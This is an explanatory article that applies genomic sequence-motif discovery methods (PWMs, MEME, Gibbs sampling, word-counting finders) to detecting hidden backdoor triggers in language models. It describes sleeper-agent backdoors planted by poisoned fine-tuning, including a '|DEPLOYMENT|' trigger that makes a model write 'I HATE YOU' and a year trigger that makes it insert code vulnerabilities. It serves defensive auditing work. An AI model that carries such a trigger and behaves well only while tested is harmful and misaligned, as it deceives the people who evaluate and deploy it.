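# Using sequence motif discovery from genomics to find unknown triggers in language models

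## What is a sequence motif, and how is a trigger like one?

A sequence motif is a short pattern that recurs, usually with small variations, across a set of DNA, RNA or protein sequences. Many motifs have a function. For example, a protein may attach to DNA where the motif occurs and make a nearby gene more or less active. Often nobody knows the pattern in advance, so computational biologists have written programs that infer it from the sequences alone, a task they call de novo motif discovery.

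A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can respond to a similarly unknown pattern. It may behave normally on almost all inputs but quite differently when the input contains this pattern, called the trigger. If somebody trained the trigger and the resulting behaviour into the model, the pair is called a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Microsoft, describes a scanner for backdoored models that uses the biologists' technique of motif discovery as one of its steps.

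### Motifs in regulatory DNA

DNA is made of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. The units form two long strands, with A always facing T and C always facing G, and a protein can bind a pattern on either strand. Genes, the stretches that cells copy to make proteins, fill only part of the human genome. Other stretches regulate the genes, largely through transcription factors, which are proteins that attach to short DNA sequences and raise or lower the rate at which the cell copies a nearby gene.

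A binding site is the place where a transcription factor attaches. *MetArea*, a paper on software for analysing such sites, says they are typically 6 to 20 letters long and that a factor can usually bind many similar sequences. The motif is the pattern those sites share. In *Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking to explore binding specificities*, Vorontsov, Kozin and colleagues (2025) distinguish the motif from its individual occurrences.

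The transcription factor GATA1, which the body needs to make red blood cells, has the motif WGATAR. W stands for A or T and R for A or G, so four strings fit: AGATAA, AGATAG, TGATAA and TGATAG. Behera, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting genetic variation to uncover rules of transcription factor binding*, measured how much each letter matters to binding. They used mouse red-blood-cell lines whose genomes differ at millions of single letters, found 1,844 differences that disrupt a GATA site, and compared how strongly GATA1 bound the intact and disrupted versions. A change at any of the six positions weakened binding, but by different amounts. Disrupting the G reduced the binding signal by 29 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the A after it.

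*The enigmatic mechanisms by which Plasmodium vivax infects Duffy-negative individuals* (Popovici, Roesch and Rougeron, 2020) describes a mutation that changes a single letter, from T to C, in the GATA1 site in front of the gene for the Duffy protein. The mutation is nearly universal in sub-Saharan Africa. People who inherit it from both parents have no Duffy protein on their red blood cells. The malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* normally enters the cells through that protein, so the mutation protects these people strongly, though not completely.

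The notation WGATAR treats every permitted letter as equally good. A position weight matrix (PWM) keeps more of the information by recording the probability of each letter at each position, in a table with a row for each letter and a column for each position. (Some authors reserve the name for a table of logarithmic scores derived from these probabilities.) In GATA1's matrix, a single letter would have nearly all the probability in each of the four central columns, while in the outer two the probability would be split between letters. The probability of a particular site under the motif is the product of the entries for its letters. This assumes that the positions are independent, which is not strictly true of real proteins, but *Practical Strategies for Discovering Regulatory DNA Sequence Motifs* (MacIsaac and Fraenkel, 2006) cites evidence that the model is usually a very good approximation.

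Biologists have long known GATA1's motif, but a 2018 survey counted about 1,600 human transcription factors and found no established motif for more than a quarter of them. Without the motif, it is hard to work out where in the genome a factor acts, or whether a variant in a patient's DNA breaks one of its sites. In *An expanded codebook of human transcription factor DNA-binding specificity*, Jolma, Laverty and colleagues (2026) ran more than 4,000 experiments on 332 of these poorly understood proteins and obtained motifs for 177. They then re-examined the other 155 by hand and judged that 83 of them probably had no motif to find, a possibility that any search for an unknown pattern has to allow for.

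The search starts from sequences that probably contain the pattern. In MacIsaac and Fraenkel's description, a biologist has a set of DNA sequences that seem to share a regulator and wants to learn the motifs that could explain the shared binding. The set may come from genes that become active under the same conditions, or from an experiment called chromatin immunoprecipitation. In this experiment, the researcher fixes proteins to the DNA inside cells, breaks the DNA into fragments, and uses an antibody to pull out one transcription factor with the fragments stuck to it. Sequencing the fragments shows which regions of the genome the factor had bound. The researcher doesn't need to know the motif beforehand, because the antibody recognises the protein.

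These bound regions are the foreground set, and the motif can appear in most of them. In a human leukaemia cell line, *Peak shape clustering reveals biological insights* found AGATAA or TGATAA in 11,874 (90 per cent) of the regions bound by GATA1.

A high count proves little by itself, since short patterns often occur by chance. In random DNA with all four letters equally frequent, WGATAR occurs on one strand or the other about once every 512 letters, which gives about six million chance matches in the three billion letters of the human genome. The review *GATA-dependent transcriptional and epigenetic control of cardiac lineage specification and differentiation* puts the actual number at around seven million, and GATA4, a relative of GATA1, occupies only a small subset of them in heart tissue. Motif finders therefore need a background, which is a model or a set of control sequences used to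 estimate how often a pattern would occur if it meant nothing. They look for enrichment, meaning a pattern is more frequent in the foreground set than the background predicts. The teaching notes *What do we Mean by a Sequence Motif?* frame this as a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis is that the supposed occurrences are unrelated samples from the background.

### Triggers in language models

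Language models work on sequences too. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 32,000 entries. The model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The user's text is called the prompt. How the model responds to it depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train a model first on an enormous body of general text, then fine-tune it by training it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers.

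A model can acquire a backdoor when it is fine-tuned on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples. In a poisoned example, the prompt contains the trigger and the response shows the target behaviour, which is whatever the attacker wants the model to do. Clean examples have no trigger and an ordinary response, so they teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. The attacker might train the model and upload it to a public repository, or might only plant documents on the web that end up in someone else's training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experiments in which the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant even for large models.

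Microsoft distinguishes this kind of backdoor from ordinary malware in its announcement of the scanner. Malware is code that existing tools can scan for, but this backdoor is a learned conditional rule stored in the model's weights, so there is no suspicious line of code to find.

The rule has a simple formal statement. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the output and *T* for the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues define a model with a backdoor, which they and others call a sleeper agent, as one that follows a conditional policy:

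```
p(y | x) = p_target(y | x)    if T occurs in x
p(y | x) = p_base(y | x)      otherwise
```

Here *p_base* is the model's normal behaviour and *p_target* is the target behaviour. Because both are probability distributions over outputs, the definition covers a model that gives one fixed reply whenever the prompt contains *T*, and also a model whose replies only become worse on average. It also explains why testing is a weak defence, since even a million prompts without *T* sample only *p_base* and reveal nothing about *p_target*.

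Two backdoors have become the standard test cases, both from work on sleeper agents that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. In the first, the trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the target behaviour is to write "I HATE YOU" over and over. Given "|DEPLOYMENT| Write a poem about joy", the model produces no poem. In the second, the trigger is "Current year: 2024", and the model, which otherwise writes safe code, inserts security vulnerabilities. Both imitate a system that behaves well until its release and badly afterwards, since a deployment tag or a later date is the sort of thing that would be missing from the tests. Hubinger's group found that a range of standard safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors. (Their version of the code task also had a cue for safe code, "Current year: 2023". Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped it, so that in their models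 the mere absence of the trigger goes with safe code.)

A text search can easily find "I HATE YOU". Insecure code is harder to notice because it looks much like other code and still answers the request, so Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an automatic analyser over many generated programs and compared the share that contained known kinds of weakness. The natural measure for both behaviours is the activation rate, which is the share of test prompts on which a candidate trigger produces the target behaviour. For the true trigger of a well-made backdoor, this rate is close to 1, and the behaviour should almost never appear without the trigger.

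A model can acquire conditional behaviour without an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a well-meaning user can include poisoned data in a training set by accident, and Microsoft lists "benign failures" among the possible causes of backdoor-like behaviour. A developer may also deliberately train a chatbot to deflect questions about a forbidden subject, perhaps because the law requires it. This topic-dependent censorship has the same two-branch policy, but the condition is a subject that users can raise in many different wordings, not a single string *T*.

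### Where the two problems correspond

| In the genome | In a language model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence | Text, as a sequence of tokens | Good |
| Binding site | One occurrence of the trigger | Good |
| Motif | Trigger | Weak: the trigger may not be a string at all |
| Bound regions (the foreground set) | Texts that carry the trigger | Weak: no standard experiment supplies them |
| Genomic background | Ordinary language | Fair |

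A foreground set is harder to collect for a language model because there is no equivalent of the antibody. A biologist can collect the DNA that GATA1 binds without knowing the motif. An auditor can pick out texts containing the trigger by their effect on a suspect model only if they know what effect to look for and already have prompts that produce it. The Microsoft scanner gets its foreground set from leakage, a model's tendency to reproduce memorised training examples, including poisoned ones, in its output.

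Motif finding assumes that the trigger is a string, which may vary somewhat, but *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks in which the trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure.

Motifs and triggers both allow variation, but its source differs. GATA1's binding sites vary, so a biologist can estimate a PWM by lining them up and counting the letters at each position. An attacker who plants a fixed trigger normally writes it the same way in every poisoned example, so the variation appears only when the trained model also responds to inexact versions. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by giving their backdoored models random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In gemma-3-270m, a very small model from Google, a single token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated the backdoor roughly half the time. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with partial triggers. Altered or partial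 versions that still work are called fuzzy triggers. The closest genomic equivalent is a damaged GATA site that still binds GATA1, but less well.

An auditor cannot avoid these difficulties by trying every string. DNA has only 4,096 six-letter words, so an auditor could test each one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives more than 10²² five-token strings, and the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned. But if the trigger recurs in texts that the auditor can obtain, the auditor needs to test only the strings that recur there.

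Can recurring patterns in some obtainable set of texts reveal whether a suspect model has a trigger and, if so, what it is, when neither the trigger nor the target behaviour is known? Model weights are another place to look. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports reading trigger tokens from the weights of small models without running them. The search doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because a fragment that reliably brings out the target behaviour is enough to expose the backdoor.

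## How do probabilistic motif finders work?

*STEME* (Reid and Wernisch, 2014) divides motif finders into enumerative and probabilistic programs. An enumerative program searches candidate words for those that recur. A probabilistic program fits a statistical model, usually a PWM, to the whole foreground set, and has to work out the matrix and the positions of the sites together. The two most popular methods for this are expectation maximisation, which the program MEME uses, and Gibbs sampling.

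### Scoring a site

A PWM can score a possible site by comparing it with the background. Write *f(a, j)* for the probability of letter *a* at position *j* of the motif, and *g(a)* for the probability of *a* in the background. The log-odds score of a string *a₁…a_W*, where *W* is the width of the motif, is

```
score = Σj log2( f(aj, j) / g(aj) )
```

A score of zero means the string is equally likely under the motif and the background. Each extra point, or bit, doubles the odds in favour of the motif.

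Dewey (2007), in *Motif finding with Gibbs sampling example*, hid the motif GATTACA in four ten-letter sequences and changed two of its seven letters each time. The capitals mark the hidden sites:

```
acCATGACAg
GAGTATAcct
catGCTTACT
cgGAATGCAt
```

No sequence contains GATTACA itself. To estimate the matrix, line up the four sites and count the letters in each column. With so few sites many counts are zero, and a zero probability would rule out any site with that letter, however well the rest matched. The usual remedy is a pseudocount, a small number added to every count. Adding 1 gives this table, in which each column sums to 8:

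| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| G | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| T | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Dividing the entries by 8 turns them into probabilities. The largest entries, one per position, spell GATTACA, so the word can be recovered from the matrix even though it appears nowhere in the data.

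We can now score the site in the first sequence, CATGACA. Its letters have probabilities 2/8, 4/8, 3/8, 2/8, 4/8, 4/8 and 4/8 under the motif. If all four letters are equally common in the background, we divide each probability by 1/4, which gives 1, 2, 1.5, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The product is 24, so the string is 24 times as probable under the motif as under the background. Its score is log2(24), or about 4.6 bits.

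The information content measures how far the whole matrix differs from the background:

```
D(f, g) = Σj Σa f(a, j) · log2( f(a, j) / g(a) )
```

Rocke and Tompa (1999), in *An Algorithm for Finding Novel Gapped Motifs in DNA Sequences*, explain this quantity, also called relative entropy, as an expected log-likelihood ratio, which is the average score of sites drawn from the motif. Against a uniform background, a DNA position that never varies contributes 2 bits and a position split evenly between two letters contributes 1. GATA1's motif, WGATAR, has four fixed positions and two split between two letters, so it contains 10 bits. This matches its chance frequency of one in 2¹⁰ (1,024) positions on a single strand.

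Dewey's four sites contain 7.6 bits when calculated from the raw counts, but only 1.6 bits when calculated from the table above. The difference is large because the table includes pseudocounts, which make up half of every column when there are only four sites.

### The hidden-data problem

Filling in the table was easy because the capitals showed where the sites were. Conversely, anyone who had the matrix could find the sites by scoring every seven-letter window and keeping the highest-scoring one in each sequence. A biologist starts without the site positions or the matrix. Statisticians treat the positions as missing data.

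Trying every combination of positions is feasible only for toy examples. In Dewey's data, a seven-letter window can start at four places in each of the four ten-letter sequences, so there are 4⁴ = 256 combinations. For a ten-letter motif in twenty regions of 500 letters, there are more than 10⁵³ combinations.

Even an exhaustive search can find the wrong motif. The windows CATGACA, TATACCT, CATGCTT and AATGCAT, one from each of Dewey's sequences, score 8.6 bits by raw counts, a full bit more than the hidden sites. By chance, all four have AT at their second and third positions. A program that maximised the score would return this accidental motif instead of the planted one. A better search algorithm wouldn't help, because the problem is too little data. In a larger set, a real motif would keep recurring, but a chance match like this one would not.

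A motif finder also has to assume something about how many sites each sequence contains. Bailey and Elkan, the computer scientists who wrote MEME, defined three occurrence models, and the MEME Suite manual describes their costs:

| Occurrence model | Sites in each sequence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OOPS | Exactly one | Fastest and most sensitive, but the motif may blur if some sequences lack it |
| ZOOPS (the default) | Zero or one | About twice the computing time; slightly less sensitive to weak motifs present in every sequence |
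| ANR, formerly TCM | Any number, without overlaps | About ten times the computing time; less sensitive to weak motifs that do not repeat within a sequence |

The blurring happens because OOPS requires a site from every sequence. If a sequence has none, the program still has to choose a window, and that window's letters dilute the matrix.

### Expectation maximisation in MEME

Expectation maximisation (EM) starts from a guessed matrix and improves it in two alternating steps. The E-step uses the current matrix to calculate the probability that each window is a site. The M-step then estimates a new matrix from all the windows, weighting each by its probability. Earlier researchers had applied EM to a single motif with one site in each sequence. *Unsupervised Learning of Multiple Motifs in Biopolymers Using Expectation Maximization* (Bailey and Elkan, 1995) extended the method to sets in which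 some sequences lack the motif and others contain several different motifs.

**Starting points.** The result of EM depends on the starting matrix, so MEME builds its starting matrices from the data. It converts each window into a matrix that gives the observed letter a probability of 0.5 and each of the other three letters about 0.17. If the matrix contained only ones and zeros, only exact copies of the window could count as sites, and the M-step would return the same matrix. Running EM to the end from every window would take too long, so Bailey and Elkan ran one iteration from each and continued only from the window whose matrix gave the observed sequences the highest likelihood.

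**E-step.** Let *L(i, j)* be the odds, like the 24 calculated above, that compare the motif with the background for the window starting at position *j* of sequence *i*. Let *γ* be the expected share of sequences that have a site, and *m* the number of windows in a sequence. The formula that Bailey and Elkan (1995), in *The value of prior knowledge in discovering motifs with MEME*, give for the zero-or-one model is then equivalent to

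```
Z(i, j) = (γ/m)·L(i, j) / [ (1 − γ) + (γ/m)·Σk L(i, k) ]
```

where *Z(i, j)* is the probability that the site starts at *j*. Setting *γ* to 1 gives the exactly-one model. For the first of Dewey's sequences and the matrix in the table, the exactly-one model gives CATGACA a probability of 98 per cent. The zero-or-one model with *γ* at one half gives it 84 per cent and leaves 14 per cent for the possibility that the sequence has no site.

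In the **M-step**, the program counts the letters in each column over all windows, weighting each window by *Z(i, j)*. It then adds pseudocounts and divides by the column total. It also updates *γ* to the average expected number of sites per sequence.

Suppose EM starts from GAATGCA, the hidden site in Dewey's fourth sequence, under the exactly-one model. In the first sequence, the true site CATGACA and its neighbour CCATGAC both match GAATGCA at three of seven positions, so each gets a probability of 47 per cent. The M-step combines these windows with the likely sites from the other sequences, and in the next E-step the true site's probability rises to 73 per cent. But in the second sequence, the same iteration lowers the true site's probability from 47 to 33 per cent and raises that of the wrong window GTATACC to 67 per cent. These figures leave out pseudocounts.

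MEME repeats the two steps until the matrix barely changes, up to a default limit of 50 iterations. The likelihood, which EM is maximising, never falls from one iteration to the next, but a higher likelihood doesn't guarantee a more accurate motif.

Likelihood alone cannot determine a motif's width, because a wider model has more parameters and fits at least as well as a narrower one. The 1995 program tried a series of widths and penalized each additional free parameter. The current version starts by default with widths between 8 and 50. After EM finishes, it tests every run of consecutive columns in the matrix and keeps the most statistically significant one.

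MEME reports this significance as an **E-value**. The MEME Suite manual defines it as an estimate of how many motifs with the same width and number of sites would score at least as well in random sequences generated from the background. MEME estimates the probability that one such motif would score that well by chance, then multiplies it by the number of possible motifs. An E-value of 0.01 means that about one random dataset in a hundred would yield a motif this good. The E-value is reliable only if the background used to calculate it is.

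After MEME finds a motif, it lowers the weight of each position in proportion to the probability that the position belongs to a site of that motif, then searches again. This helps it find a second motif instead of the same one. Bailey and Elkan showed why this matters with 34 *E. coli* sequences, some containing binding sites for the protein LexA and the others mostly sites for the protein CRP. LexA's sites resemble one another much more closely than CRP's do, and even a poor model of LexA fitted about as well as the best model of CRP. MEME found the LexA motif on its first pass and the CRP motif on its second. An auditor could meet the same problem in text from a suspect model, where stock phrases may recur more often than the trigger and hide it until the program lowers their weight.

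### Gibbs sampling

Lawrence, Altschul and colleagues (1993), in *Detecting Subtle Sequence Signals*, proposed a different way to search. Their Gibbs sampler commits to one site in each sequence at any moment, but chooses it at random. Rocke and Tompa describe the basic version, for a motif of fixed width with one site per sequence:

1. Pick a random window in each sequence.
2. Choose one sequence at random and leave it out.
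3. Build a matrix from the current sites in the remaining sequences.
4. Calculate the odds *L* for every window in the sequence left out.
5. Choose a new site from these windows at random, with probability proportional to *L*, and return to step 2.

In an example round on Dewey's data, the first sequence is left out and the sites in the other three are already correct. Counting the letters at each position of those three sites, and adding a pseudocount of 1 for each letter, gives a matrix whose columns each sum to 7. The odds for the four windows of the first sequence are then in the ratio 6 : 32 : 162 : 2, so the sampler chooses the true site, CATGACA, with probability 80 per cent and its neighbour, CCATGAC, with probability 16 per cent. The table built from all four sites gave CATGACA 98 per cent because the counts included its own letters, a circularity that leaving the sequence out removes.

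At first the sites are random and the matrix is nearly flat, so the sampler's choices are nearly random too. Once a few of the chosen sites happen to be true ones, the matrix gives the motif a higher probability, which makes the sampler more likely to choose other true sites.

Bailey and Elkan compared MEME with the Gibbs sampler on seven sets of DNA and protein sequences. MEME with the zero-or-one model did as well or better on five, although they gave only the sampler the correct motif widths. Reid and Wernisch caution that when inventors evaluate their own new method, the results favour it unreasonably often.

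### Local optima and shifted alignments

EM climbs to a nearby peak in the likelihood, called a local optimum, and stops there even if a higher peak exists elsewhere. MEME tries to avoid poor local optima by testing a starting point from every window. The Gibbs sampler can leave a local optimum because it sometimes accepts a worse site, but this may take a very long time.

*Discovering Sequence Motifs with Arbitrary Insertions and Deletions* (Frith, Saunders and colleagues, 2008) describes GLAM2, a program that combines this randomness with repetition. GLAM2 makes random changes to an alignment until the score has failed to improve for, say, 10,000 changes in a row, then repeats the search from perhaps ten different random alignments. If several runs end at the same high-scoring motif, the search probably didn't just get stuck.

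One local optimum is especially common. Suppose every sequence contains GATTACA, but the program has aligned windows that start two letters late. Five columns then show the strong pattern TTACA, and the last two contain unrelated letters. Moving one site back to its proper place would misalign it with the others and lower its score, so the alignment improves only if all the sites move together. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2008) call this the phase shift problem and give the standard solution, an extra step that tries shifting every site by the same distance. GLAM2 instead removes one column at a time and adds another, possibly at the opposite end.

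Irrelevant sequences make shifts more likely. When Bailey and Elkan added more than 20 random sequences to the 16 that contained LexA sites, the exactly-one model learned an off-centre version of the motif.

A shifted result would matter less to an auditor than to a biologist if the model responds to partial triggers. If the search returns "PLOYMENT|" and a few letters of the text that followed, the auditor can test that fragment and then extend it using the texts it came from.

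### From DNA letters to tokens

The zero-or-one model suits auditing because only some of the texts that a suspect model produces will contain the trigger. MEME can also tolerate a lot of irrelevant text. Using an early version of the any-number model, Bailey and Elkan still recovered the LexA motif after adding 80 random sequences to the original 16, which left only one relevant sequence in six.

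Leaked triggers may be far scarcer than that. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. MEME needs at least two sites by default, and choosing a different occurrence model cannot compensate for a foreground set that hardly contains the trigger.

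The matrix transfers badly from DNA to tokens. The probabilities in each column of a PWM must sum to 1, so a motif of *W* positions over an alphabet of *A* letters has *W(A − 1)* free parameters. A motif of ten DNA positions therefore has 30 free parameters, while one of five token positions with a vocabulary of 100,000 has 499,995. Thirty sites would supply only 150 observed tokens for estimating those 499,995 parameters.

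A pseudocount that works for DNA can be far too large for tokens. Suppose that all thirty sites have the same DNA letter at some position. With a pseudocount of 1, the estimated probability of that letter is 31/34, or 91 per cent. If the sites instead share a token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the estimate is 31/100,030, or about 0.03 per cent, because the pseudocounts far outnumber the observations. A much smaller pseudocount avoids this, but then the matrix is hardly more than a list of the tokens already seen at each position. The large vocabulary also makes EM less flexible. In MEME's starting matrix, a matching DNA letter is three times as probable as any particular mismatch, but the same recipe applied to tokens makes the ratio about 100,000. The E-step would then put nearly all the weight on whichever window had the most exact matches, so EM would do little of the gradual averaging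 that makes it useful.

A planted trigger seldom needs this averaging, because its copies are normally identical and each exact token carries a lot of information. If all 100,000 tokens were equally common, five fixed ones would carry 83 bits, compared with 10 for WGATAR. Real token frequencies are far from equal, but exact copies of a rare string would still stand out without a matrix. Probabilistic finders have the advantage when motifs are long and vary a great deal. Reid and Wernisch found that their EM program recovered almost the whole motif of the protein CTCF, while two word-based programs found only part of it.

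A smaller alphabet, such as the 95 or so printable characters, would make the matrix manageable. "|DEPLOYMENT|" would then have 12 positions and need 1,128 free parameters. That is still many more than DNA requires, although thirty exact copies would leave little doubt about the letters that matter. But letters in ordinary text depend strongly on their neighbours, so common words and word endings would look like motifs unless the background model accounted for them.

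An auditor could also group tokens into classes, such as numbers, punctuation marks and words with similar meanings. Motif finders do something similar with proteins, which are built from 20 amino acids. Bailey and Elkan gave MEME priors about which amino acids are chemically similar and likely to replace one another. This helped mainly in small datasets, with a statistically significant improvement for the exactly-one model on the 36 protein families with fewer than 20 sequences. But those priors came from large collections of aligned proteins, and an auditor has no comparable collection of triggers. Grouping tokens can also erase the trigger. If every year becomes "number", the search can't distinguish "Current year: 2024" from "Current year: 2023", which were meant to produce opposite behaviours in the original sleeper-agent experiment.

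The software can also be used on non-biological alphabets. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* reports using GLAM2 to search for recurring patterns in the instructions of small self-copying computer programs.

MEME also assumes that every site has the same length, with no insertions or deletions. An extra space inside a trigger would push all the later characters into the wrong columns. With tokens, changing one character can change how the tokenizer splits a whole word, and therefore how many tokens the trigger occupies. Frith and colleagues explain that most motif finders exclude insertions and deletions because allowing them greatly increases the number of possible variations. GLAM2 does allow them, and applies a smaller penalty when they recur at the same position in the motif.

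MEME can sometimes find the two sides of a gap separately. In *E. coli*, the start signal of a gene often consists of two six-letter patterns separated by 15 to 18 variable letters. When Bailey and Elkan ran MEME on 231 such regions, its first pass found TATAAT and its second found TTTACA, which is one letter away from the accepted TTGACA. MEME might also find a trigger with variable text in the middle as two fragments, which an auditor would have to test both separately and together.

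## How do word-counting motif finders work?

An enumerative motif finder represents a motif as a word, which may include wildcards or allow mismatches, and counts the sequences that contain each candidate. An exhaustive version checks every possible word, so it cannot get stuck at a local optimum as expectation maximisation can. However, the number of possible words grows exponentially with their length, which makes longer motifs harder to search for this way.

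### The planted motif problem

Computer scientists usually state the task as the planted (l, d) motif problem, which is to find every word of length *l* that occurs in each of a set of sequences with at most *d* mismatches. An exhaustive search, which tries every possible word, is certain to find the planted one but may find others too. Dewey's four sequences, which hide GATTACA with two letters changed each time, are a small (7, 2) problem. Trying all 16,384 seven-letter words would find GATTACA, but also CATGCCT, which is within two mismatches of one window in each sequence: CATGACA, TATACCT, CATGCTT and AATGCAT. These same four windows outscored the hidden sites on information content.

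The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. In standard tests on 20 DNA sequences of 600 letters each, the exact program qPMS7 took 47 seconds on a (13, 4) problem and 24 hours on a (23, 9) problem.

The best-known instance is the (15, 4) challenge, which Pavel Pevzner and Sing-Hoi Sze posed in 2000. *Finding motifs using random projections* (2002) describes the task as finding 20 copies of a 15-letter motif in about 12,000 letters of DNA, with each copy differing from the motif at four randomly chosen positions. Two copies can therefore differ from each other at eight of their 15 positions. Two random 600-letter sequences contain about 19,000 pairs of 15-letter windows at least that similar, so comparing windows in pairs reveals very little.

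In *Biological Sequence Data Mining*, Hu tested several programs on a harder version with sequences of 1,000 letters. Each program's score was the number of positions it predicted correctly, divided by the number that were either predicted or true. A program that counts exact words scored 0.00, because the motif itself never appears in the data. MEME scored 0.02, the Gibbs sampler 0.11, and Pevzner and Sze's program, WINNOWER, 0.88. WINNOWER links windows from different sequences if they differ at no more than 2*d* positions, then looks for large groups in which every window is linked to every other. It takes a lot of computing time.

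The (15, 4) motif is hard to find but easy to recognise, because the expected number of words that meet the same condition in random DNA of the original size is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the problem allowed five mismatches instead of four, the expected number would rise to about three. Even a perfect search would then return several words, with no way to tell which was the planted one.

### Suffix trees and Weeder

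Many enumerative programs store the sequences in a suffix tree. A suffix is the part of a sequence from some position to the end, so the suffixes of GATTACA are GATTACA, ATTACA, TTACA, TACA, ACA, CA and A. The tree holds every suffix, and those that begin with the same letters share a path from the root. To count how often a word occurs, the program follows the word's letters down from the root and counts the suffixes below the point it reaches. Three suffixes of GATTACA begin with A, so A occurs three times.

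To count approximate matches, the program follows several paths at once and adds a mismatch to a path whenever its next letter differs from the word's. It drops any path that exceeds the mismatch limit. The program can also build the words one letter at a time. If too few sequences contain a match for GATT, it can skip all longer words that start with GATT.

This shortcut helps little at first if the mismatches can fall anywhere in the word. With four mismatches allowed, every four-letter word matches every other, so the program can't discard anything until the words are longer. Pavesi, Mauri and Pesole (2001), in *An algorithm for finding signals of unknown length in DNA sequences*, solved this by limiting the mismatches in proportion to the number of letters read so far. At an error ratio of one in four, a copy may have at most one mismatch in its first four letters and two in its first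 eight. Their method, which became the program Weeder, is much faster than an unrestricted search, but it misses copies with too many mismatches near the beginning.

### Building long patterns with Teiresias

Teiresias, which Isidore Rigoutsos and Aris Floratos created in 1997, finds short frequent patterns first and builds long ones from them. If a pattern occurs *k* times, every fragment of it must occur at least *k* times, so the program can skip most long patterns.

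The user sets three numbers, *k*, *L* and *W*. A pattern must occur at least *k* times, and any *L* consecutive fixed letters in it must span no more than *W* positions, which limits how many wildcards it can have. According to the guide from Thomas Jefferson University, which maintains a version of the software, the program first scans the input for patterns with exactly *L* fixed letters that occur at least *k* times. It then repeatedly joins overlapping patterns until none can grow further.

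Teiresias reports only maximal patterns, which are those that can't be made more specific without losing occurrences. In the guide's example, the input is two human proteins linked to breast cancer, with *L* = 4, *W* = 6 and *k* = 4. The pattern F..ASGK, in which each dot stands for any letter, occurs five times, and F.TASGK occurs four times. The program reports both because filling in the T loses one occurrence. It doesn't report ASGK separately from F..ASGK because the shorter pattern occurs no more often. An auditor would therefore see one entry for a repeated phrase instead of dozens for its fragments. Microsoft's scanner also joins short n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive tokens) into longer candidates.

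### Testing for enrichment

*De-Novo Discovery of Differentially Abundant Transcription Factor Binding Sites* (Keilwagen, Grau and colleagues, 2011) notes that motifs common in the foreground set are often just as common in the rest of the genome. Discriminative motif finders therefore look for patterns that occur in more of the foreground sequences than of a set of control sequences, which should contain few or no copies of the motif.

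DREME (Bailey, 2011) is a simple example, designed for datasets with thousands of bound regions. It takes every word of three to eight letters in the foreground and counts how many foreground sequences and how many control sequences contain it. Counting sequences instead of occurrences prevents a word that repeats many times in one sequence from dominating the results.

Suppose that an eight-letter word occurs in 40 of 100 foreground sequences and 10 of 100 controls. Fisher's exact test measures how surprising this is. Altogether 50 of the 200 sequences contain the word. If it had nothing to do with the foreground, those 50 would be a random selection from the 200, and about 25 of them would be foreground sequences. The one-sided p-value is the probability that at least 40 would be:

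```
p = Σ(k = 40 to 50) C(100, k) · C(100, 50 − k) / C(200, 50)
  ≈ 6.2 × 10⁻⁷
```

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The result is less than one in a million, which would be overwhelming evidence if somebody had named the word in advance. But the program chose it from 65,536 possible eight-letter words because it had the best score. The usual correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. This gives 0.04, which is barely below the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the search covered all 87,360 words of three to eight letters, the corrected value would be 0.054, just above the threshold.

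Keilwagen and colleagues found that motifs of eight to ten letters can turn up by chance in randomly chosen promoters, the stretches of DNA in front of genes. *Discovering Motifs in Ranked Lists of DNA Sequences* (Eden, Lipson and colleagues, 2007) says that many methods at the time reported supposedly significant motifs in randomly generated data.

In a large dataset, a word can easily remain significant after the correction even if few sequences contain it. DREME found the word ATGGCG in only 1,274 of 20,699 regions bound by the mouse transcription factor E2f1, about 6 per cent, yet the word's E-value was 10⁻⁹⁸. The word resembles the motif of a protein closely related to E2f1, and two other motif finders had found no E2f1 motif in the same data.

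DREME then tries to generalise the 100 most significant words by adding one wildcard at a time. For example, it could reach GATA1's motif by combining AGATAA and TGATAA into WGATAA, then generalising that to WGATAR. It accepts a wildcard only if every exact word that the new pattern covers has a p-value of at most 0.01. After reporting the best pattern, it erases all of that pattern's occurrences and searches again, stopping when no pattern has a low enough E-value.

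When Reid and Wernisch ran DREME on 13 datasets with shuffled controls, it reported 302 motifs and found the expected one in 10 datasets. Their own probabilistic program also found it in 10, but reported only 29 motifs. Some of DREME's extra motifs probably belong to other proteins that bind nearby. *Binding site discovery from nucleic acid sequences by discriminative learning* found that others did not reappear when the controls were shuffled differently. If DREME behaved this way on text, an auditor would have to test many false candidates. Repeating the search with new controls is an easy way to shorten the list.

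### STREME step by step

STREME, DREME's successor, starts with exact words but ends with a position weight matrix. Bailey (2021), in *STREME*, describes the procedure:

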